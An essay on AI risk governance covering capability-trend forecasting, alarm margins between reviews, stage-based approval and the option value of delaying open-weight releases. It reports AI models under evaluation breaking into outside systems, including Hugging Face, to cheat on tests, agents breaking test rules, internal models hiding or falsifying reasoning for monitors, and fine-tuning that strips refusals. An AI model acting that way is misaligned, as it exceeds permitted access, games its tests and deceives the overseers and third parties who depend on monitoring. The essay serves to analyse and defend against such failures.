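This reply helps forecasters, who can track *p* and calculate the rest. It is less reassuring about security, where the strict score is the relevant one because a cyberattack that needs ten steps fails if any step fails. Wiblin similarly argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a straight trend line does not rule out a huge jump in practical impact.

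Researchers have since tried to forecast particular abilities, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning. They fitted a curve to the first half of a 100,000 chip-hour run, and it closely matched the model's scores in the second half. However, they scored the model on problems like those in its training, so their method may not work for abilities it wasn't being trained to have.

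Other forecasters follow the whole industry instead of a single run. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and used those times to estimate the length of task each AI model could complete half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Hacking ability may be growing faster. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously.

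Task length is more useful for forecasting than a percentage score because it can keep doubling, while a percentage score can't pass 100. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent that November. The score could not rise by that much again. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cyberattack, which is reasonable if it doesn't trust its own forecasts.

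### Did AI stay on trend in 2026?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from the public in April, was well above the trend for at least one dangerous skill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index and fitted a straight line to the scores of models released since early 2025. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The tests mostly measured exploitation, meaning the use of a known software flaw to do something unauthorised.

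Some of the jump seems to have happened late in the model's development. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, from the much better version that Anthropic's partners received in April. If we treat Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as having come out at the same time, the later work on Mythos Preview added roughly four months' worth of progress. Reviewers who had tested only the checkpoint would have approved a much weaker model than the one Anthropic shipped.

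The evidence is weaker for finding flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million of free use, and the extra searching might have found many of the same flaws with an older model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

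Whether a model is ahead of trend also depends on which models the trend is based on. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes Ramez Naam's analysis of general ability, in which the model broke the trend of Anthropic's own models but not the whole industry's. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the analysis means much. If Naam is right, a reviewer who extrapolated from Anthropic's earlier models would have been surprised, but could have avoided this by tracking all the developers.

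OpenAI's Astra may be a second example of a jump. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cyberattack. In August it warned that Astra might be Critical, based on a few days of tests and on expert assessments. Because OpenAI was uncertain, the warning doesn't establish how far ahead of trend the model was. But it does show that a developer can go from no known problem to its highest threshold in much less time than the three months between quarterly reviews.

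By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI has automated some parts of the work. Gemini 4 Argon scored above trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. Managers decide on both in advance, so a stage plan could have allowed for such a jump.

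A model's hacking ability can jump while its overall index rises steadily, because an average over many abilities can hide a large change in one. The steady rate may also not last. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, now considers AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) goes further and says that this help has made AI advance "drastically faster" since about the summer. Both executives run companies that benefit from a reputation for rapid progress, but Amodei was arguing for a slowdown. A reviewer should at least allow for the possibility that progress will accelerate.

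### How much margin does a review need?

A company can allow for growth between reviews by setting an alarm level below the danger level. Suppose an ability doubles every *D* months and reviews are Δ months apart. By the next review, it will have grown by a factor of 2^(Δ/*D*). If a jump worth *J* months of normal progress also happens in that time, it multiplies the ability by another 2^(*J*/*D*). For a model just under the alarm level to stay under the danger level until the next review, the company needs:

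*alarm level ≤ danger level ÷ 2^((Δ + J)/D)*

With the British government's doubling time of four months and a review every three months, the length of task a model can complete grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, between reviews if there is no jump. Allowing for a jump equal to seven months of progress, like the one Epoch AI measured, raises the factor to 2^(10/4), or about 5.7. If the danger level is a hacking task that would take an expert 40 hours, the alarm should go off at about 24 hours if we assume no jump and 7 hours if we allow for one.

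The table gives the factor for other intervals and jumps, with *D* still at four months. The jumps of 3 and 13 months are the ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval.

| Time between reviews | No jump | 3-month jump | 7-month jump | 13-month jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 11.3 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 16.0 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 26.9 |

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, so a company relying on such reports alone would need one of the margins in the lower two rows. Monthly reviews would help, but with a possible seven-month jump, the alarm would still have to be set at a quarter of the danger level.

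These figures illustrate the size of the problem and are not recommended settings. The rule assumes that doubling is meaningful on the chosen scale, that growth is steady apart from a single jump no larger than *J*, and that tests bring out everything the model can do. The last assumption fails if models already score near the maximum on a test. The example also combines a doubling time from one source with a jump that Epoch AI measured on a different scale.

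The rule also assumes that the company responds instantly. If it needs a month to put safeguards in place, that month must be added to the exponent, and the factor rises from 5.7 to 2^(11/4), or 6.7. An out-of-date doubling time can also make the factor too small. A reviewer who still believed that hacking ability doubled every eight months would use a factor of 1.3 for a three-month interval with no jump. At the new rate, a model that had fallen just short of triggering the alarm would end the three months 30 per cent above the danger level.

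A large margin is expensive when no jump comes. A model family that trips the seven-hour alarm would normally take another ten months to reach the 40-hour danger level, and during that time the company would be paying for safeguards it didn't yet need. After a few such alarms, managers will be tempted to raise the alarm level, and they could point to the harmless alarms to justify it, just as NASA's managers could point to successful flights with damaged O-rings.

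### Harm before release

A margin protects people only if the company acts before the model can hurt anyone, and a model can cause harm long before its release review. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation acted without permission on outside organisations' computer systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was for internal research. The company never meant to release it, so a review tied to release would not have examined it.

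The events also happened too quickly for scheduled reviews to catch reliably. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. The security alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July. A review held every three months would have had about a one in eight chance of falling in the 11 days between the start of the attack and the alert, and even then the reviewers might not have known about the attack.

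Better forecasts of ability wouldn't have been enough. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that existing tests had already shown that frontier models could carry out an attack like this if their safeguards were off. In simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 consistently took over a whole corporate network, a task that would take human experts several working days. It was hard to predict the details of the incident, or that the models would be ready to do such a thing merely to cheat on a test. A tolerance set only on ability would not have covered that readiness.

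Researchers have made some progress in forecasting what models are inclined to do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how a small sample of requests can indicate how often a model will misbehave when it receives up to a thousand times more. But such a forecast assumes that later requests resemble the sample, which makes it much harder to apply to agents that work for days and react to what they find.

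Internal tests can be riskier than ordinary use, because developers often remove safeguards to find out the worst a model can do. OpenAI later measured how readily its models would break into computer infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, protections that customers had but the company's research systems lacked. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Rep. Lieu's website, describes similar trouble at Meta, where a model still in development got into an outside system after an independent testing company set up the test wrongly.

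More recent reports suggest that the gap between internal and public models has widened. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They describe unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, but neither company disputes the description in the replies Mills quotes.

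Some people at the companies want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the most capable models would then never go through a release review. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those in the July incident but more capable could take over much of the internet's computing machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one person's forecast about systems nobody has built, but the harm it describes wouldn't depend on a product launch.

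### Reviews that follow the model

If calendar reviews come too late, a company can tie them to something else, for example increases in computing power. Anthropic's earlier policy, with an assessment after each fourfold increase in effective compute, protected against a developer scaling up faster than expected. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) gives some support to steps of about that size. Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict whether larger models would acquire the ability without such training. In some cases the predictions worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

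A compute trigger can miss gains from better training data, new software tools or many copies of a model working together. Test results are a more direct trigger because they measure the ability itself. A team could run a short automatic test on a checkpoint every week and call a full review if the score passed the alarm level.

Suppose a seven-month jump builds up evenly over four weeks of training, and the team tests the model every week. Each week adds 1.75 months of progress from the jump and about 0.25 months of normal progress, so the factor between tests is 2^(2/4), or 1.4. Under the margin rule, the alarm for a 40-hour danger level could then go off at 28 hours instead of 7, with fewer false alarms and no loss of protection. If the whole jump arrived in one week, perhaps because the team gave the model a powerful new tool, the factor would be 2^(7.25/4), or 3.5. Teams should therefore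 test again before anyone uses the new tool, without waiting for the next weekly test.

Weekly tests would have to use few resources, and such tests are the most likely to miss a hidden ability. OpenAI's caution over Astra is encouraging on this point. Campos and colleagues also propose that developers do the slow work before training starts, including using scaling laws to predict which safeguards they will need. During the run, the team would mainly have to measure the model and look for dangers nobody had foreseen.

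Any review is too slow for harm that unfolds in hours, so a developer needs to be able to pause without waiting for a meeting. OpenAI now runs detectors on a model's internal activity at every token it generates, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

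An hour is quick enough for an attack that takes days. But OpenAI knew about the July incident when it improved its monitors, so a test on that incident probably overstates how well they work. The next incident may look different. The monitoring also relies heavily on the reasoning that models write out as they work, and Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the monitors. A company can't treat a pause system as reliable for a much more capable model just because it worked on the last one.

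PRINCE2's exception process would have addressed a different weakness. An internal team at OpenAI noticed agents breaking the rules of their tests in late May, about six weeks before the main events. In early July, the leaders handling a related security problem still didn't appreciate what that team had seen, and evaluations resumed after repairs. If the runs had carried a tolerance of zero for unauthorised access, the first case would have been an exception, which the manager would have had to take to the board. The board might have misjudged it too, but the warning would have reached people with the authority to stop the work.

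OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These rules are the part of its response most like PRINCE2, but they still depend on staff to recognise a warning and report it against their own project. The evaluators Anthropic has promised to embed could help, because Amodei wants them to assess training processes as well as finished models, and to report incidents. As outsiders present every week, they could raise an exception that the project team would prefer to handle quietly.

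### Must the comparison give up its dates?

Fixed review dates aren't enough on their own when a model's abilities can jump between them, but the comparison with PRINCE2 still holds. PRINCE2 doesn't require boards to space their decisions evenly, and a board can shorten a stage when it can't see far ahead. An AI developer can do the same by authorising training only until the next alarm or a set date, whichever comes first. The date is needed because tests can fail without anyone noticing, and because a rival's release can remove the reason for a project without changing any test score.

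The comparison is weaker when nobody can put a limit on the jump. The margin rule needs a value for *J*, and Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months for an already tested model gives some idea of how uncertain that value is. At the top of the interval, with quarterly reviews, the alarm would have to be set at one-sixteenth of the danger level. Many frontier models would already be above that, so the alarm could no longer separate safe stages from dangerous ones.

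In that case, the board has to base its approval on the safeguards around the work. They must be strong enough for the most capable model the stage could plausibly produce, because the board may not get another chance to strengthen them. By the earlier figures, a team that starts a three-month stage with a model capable of ten-hour hacking tasks should contain it as if it could do tasks of about 57 hours. If the team can't build containment that strong, the board should authorise a shorter stage or a smaller run. If even that could produce a model the team can't contain, the board should refuse.

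## How does a release that cannot be undone change the decision?

A board that refuses the next stage still controls what the team has built, but a developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up that control to everyone who downloads them. A later premature close would end the developer's own work, but even if the developer deleted its copies, people elsewhere would go on using the model.

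### What the developer can no longer do

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched back to the old version. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which soon had more than 3 million downloads a month. If testers had found the same faults in that model, OpenAI could have offered a corrected version but couldn't have made anyone use it.

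People usually want updates to ordinary software because a security flaw puts them at risk. Someone planning an attack with a model has no reason to install a version that refuses to help, so a voluntary update reaches careful users but not the ones the developer is worried about.

Safeguards are just as hard to maintain. Filters and monitors are separate programs, so a person with a private copy of the model can run it without them. Further training can also remove the model's refusals. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its own researchers trained a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

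### Degrees of reversibility

Solaiman ranks kinds of access to a model by how open they are. Ranking them by how much of that access a developer can later withdraw gives nearly the same order.

| Kind of access | What the developer can still do | What it cannot get back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Shut the model down and delete it | Damage already done, and the model's contributions to its successors |
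| Hosted, for chosen people | Block accounts, add filters, withdraw the model | Answers already given |
| Hosted, for anyone | The same, with many more people to watch | Answers already given, and rival models trained on them |
| Split between the user's machine and the developer's | Switch off its own part | The user's part |
| Download for approved people | Refuse new applicants | Every copy, and any copies of those |
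| Open-weight release | Take down its own download page | Every copy, wherever it is |
| Weights, training data and code | The same | Every copy, and the means to build another |

The biggest step is from split access, where the developer keeps back part of the model, to download, because people can then run the whole model without the developer. Split access might serve as a halfway stage, but Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily rebuild a small missing part. Nobody yet knows how much of a frontier model a developer would have to keep back to prevent this.

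Approving each person who downloads a model is a weak barrier. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about two weeks the parameters were circulating publicly.

Hosted access is also only partly reversible. Other developers can train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation, and those models remain if the original is withdrawn. Thieves or careless staff can also make a hosted model public, as happened to Stable Diffusion in 2022, 12 days after its hosted release. A company that hosts a dangerous model therefore accepts some chance of an open release it didn't choose.

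### The value of waiting

In economics, option value is the value of being able to decide later, with better information. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered land that a government could either preserve or develop. The government can develop preserved land later, but it can't restore a wilderness it has built on. They showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for preserving the land, even if the government is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry found in the same year that decision-makers who ignore this prospect will choose the irreversible option too often.

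Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory would bring in $600 more than it cost if the firm built it today. Waiting a year to see whether the price of its product rises or falls makes the opportunity worth $773, because the firm can then avoid building a factory that loses money. A project can therefore pass an ordinary comparison of benefits and costs and still be worth postponing.

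*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI companies that choose between cheap, reversible patches and major changes that are harder to reverse. The model predicts that a company will publish less about performance and safety just before a major change. If this is right, outsiders will have the least information just before the decisions that are hardest to reverse. The model assumes that companies maximise their own value, so it doesn't show when a release would be good for everyone else.

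The following example, with invented figures, applies option value to open weights. A developer has finished a model. If it publishes the weights now, the benefit is 10 in each of two periods, but there is a probability *p* that the model is dangerous and leads to a later harm of 100. Releasing now is worth:

*20 − 100p*

The developer could instead host the model in the first period. That is worth only 7, because some people need the weights themselves. Meanwhile it tests the model, and if the model is dangerous, the tests reveal this with probability *q*. There are three possible results in the second period:

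- The model is safe (probability 1 − *p*). The developer publishes the weights, for a benefit of 10.
- The model is dangerous and the tests reveal it (probability *pq*). The developer withdraws the model, for a benefit of 0.
- The model is dangerous and the tests miss it (probability *p*(1 − *q*)). The developer publishes the weights, for a benefit of 10 and a harm of 100, or −90.

Hosting first is therefore worth:

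*7 + 10(1 − p) − 90p(1 − q)*

The expected advantage of hosting first is 90*pq* − 3. Waiting loses 3 in every case, but avoids a loss of 90 if the model is dangerous and the tests reveal it. Hosting first is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/(30*q*), which is about 3.3 per cent for perfect tests and 6.7 per cent for tests that catch half of dangerous models. The table assumes that the tests catch 80 per cent.

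| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Host first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| 5% | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| 25% | −5.0 | 10.0 |

At 10 per cent, the benefits of releasing now exceed the costs by 10, so it passes the ordinary test. But hosting first is worth 14.2, so releasing now is still the wrong choice. Reviewers who check only whether a release is worthwhile would miss the better option.

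The example leaves out a third choice, continuing to host. Suppose the chance of danger is 20 per cent and the tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous models. Out of 100 such models, 20 are dangerous and the tests catch 16. The other 84 get clean results, but 4 of them are dangerous, so the chance of danger after a clean result is 4.8 per cent. Publishing would be worth 10 − 4.8 = 5.2 in the second period, whereas more hosting would be worth 7 if hosting is safe, so a clean test isn't always enough to justify publishing.

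But a hosted model's weights can still leak. If the chance of a leak during the first period is 10 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 3.75 per cent, even with perfect tests. Tests on a hosted model may also have a low *q*, because anyone planning serious misuse has a reason to wait until the weights are published and nobody is monitoring use. A hosted period without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the published model will be safe.

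No developer could estimate *p* well enough to use the 3.3 per cent figure as a rule. The example's structure is more useful, because it shows that waiting has value only if the developer will learn something and would act on what it learned.

### Testing for the worst case

According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI investigated before publishing gpt-oss whether attackers could train the larger model to reach the company's High level for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattack. It also investigated whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

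The researchers answered the first question by acting as an attacker would. They assumed the attacker was a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version, which had a web browser, as good as possible at biology, and to train another on 264 hacking puzzles.

The biology version improved a good deal, mostly because it no longer refused and could browse the web. It still scored below OpenAI's o3, which was below the High threshold, on all but one of the company's internal biology tests. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. The hacking version hardly improved, and neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model had not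 reached High.

This was a demanding test, because few real attackers have OpenAI's staff or methods. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have made the model perform better. They also didn't retrain the rival open models, which probably made those models look weaker than they could be.

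The study could use only the methods of 2025, but people can apply later methods to the same weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 entirely by further training GLM-5.2, which it had already published. The score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on real software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". A small criminal group could not easily do what a leading developer like Z.ai did, but the gain shows how much more capable a model can become after its release.

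Few developers test for this. Casper and colleagues know of no frontier open-weight model except gpt-oss whose developer reported such retraining tests before release.

Developers also can't yet rely on safeguards to survive modification. Some researchers train models to resist later changes, but independent testers have generally undone this with a few hundred steps of further training. Even if a defence lasted for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it. Removing dangerous material from the training data has worked better for some biological knowledge, but a model that has never learned a subject can still answer questions about it if someone supplies a textbook. Developers can't easily remove the knowledge needed for hacking, because people need much of it to defend computers.

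Z.ai did host GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners controlled access. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. It published them on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

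Axios reports a two-week delay but mentions no test result that would have cancelled the release. If Z.ai would have published the model whatever it found, the tests had no option value, although the delay gave defenders a head start. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Z.ai could have restricted this use if it had kept the model on its own servers, but after publication that choice was left to everyone with a copy. The model's download page has recorded 410,074 downloads in one month and lists 37 compressed versions.

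### The case for publishing anyway

Some people value open weights because nobody can take them away. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, every customer lost access at once, which could not have happened to people with their own copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this dependability among the benefits of open weights, along with some kinds of safety research that need the weights.

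Independence can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's models, after safeguards had stopped American frontier models from helping. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who thinks the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, finds this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

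There is also a political argument for giving people access. If only a few rich companies can run powerful models, they decide what everyone else may do with them, and Solaiman considers avoiding this concentration of power one of the main reasons for access. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone. Mozilla has long campaigned for openness, but these benefits are real. They don't depend on frontier models, so a developer could hold back the few most dangerous models without taking much from the farmers. Holding those models back could hinder work like Hugging Face's investigation more, because defenders may need a model about as good as the attackers'.

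Publishing also adds less risk when people can already download something similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only models available to the public, so the gap to the companies' unreleased models is probably larger.

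Other measurements give a wider gap for hacking. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on.

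In deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the model's gap to existing open models matters at least as much as its gap to closed models, because attackers have to get around a closed model's safeguards. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which scored 323 on Raschka's index, on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had been downloadable since 4 November. Judged by general ability alone, Ergo gave attackers little they didn't already have, while Kimi K3.1 Pro raised the level of ability that anyone could run without safeguards.

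The case for waiting is also weaker if another developer is expected to release a similar open model. Suppose half the harm in the two-period example would happen anyway. Holding back a dangerous model then prevents a harm of 50, and even with perfect tests, hosting first is worthwhile only if *p* is above 7.5 per cent. If nine-tenths of the harm would happen anyway, waiting is never worthwhile.

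*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) refines this by measuring the added risk as a delay, separately for each actor. Withholding a model's weights might not delay a government with its own AI laboratory at all, but a small criminal group might have to wait until somebody else published an equivalent. Releasing the weights can therefore add almost nothing to the risk from the government while adding a great deal to the risk from the criminal group.

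Small additions to risk can accumulate, so Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Companies could tighten the safeguards on hosted models once they noticed the total risk rising, but they cannot reverse a series of open releases.

### What the last boundary should require

At an ordinary stage boundary, a board that is unsure can approve a short stage and then review the project again. Weights cannot be published for a trial period, so the closest alternative is to host the model for another period. People who want to publish should therefore have to show that publishing is better than continuing to host, which is harder than showing that it is better than abandoning the model. In the example, publishing the weights adds a benefit of 3 in each period. A business case that included the full 10 would count benefits that people could get from hosting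 alone.

Publishing the weights also changes the safety evidence needed. When a model is hosted, reviewers can take account of filters, monitoring and the developer's power to withdraw it. Before the weights are published, they should ignore all three and examine the most dangerous version that a capable outsider could make. They should also allow for later improvements in training methods, at least until other open models overtake this one and its release no longer adds much risk. Outside testers would need access to the weights, on secure computers, to check the developer's conclusion.

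Before hosting begins, the board should write down which findings would cancel publication and who will judge them. Otherwise, publication may go ahead on schedule regardless of what the hosted period reveals. The length of any head start for defenders should also depend on what they get done. Z.ai's partners had two weeks, but waiting until maintainers had fixed the most serious flaws and delivered the fixes to users would have protected more people than a fixed date.

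These demands would be excessive for most models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the risk in context, so a model that adds nothing dangerous to what people can already download would need only a light review. Extra scrutiny is needed mainly for models that would surpass every openly available model in a dangerous ability. People also most want to publish these models, because leading models attract the most attention and users.

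After publication, the board can still warn defenders about new findings and use them to decide whether to publish the next model. Z.ai can't withdraw GLM-5.3 in response to the Firefox attacks, but it could refuse to publish a successor until it has shown that the new model won't make such attacks even cheaper.
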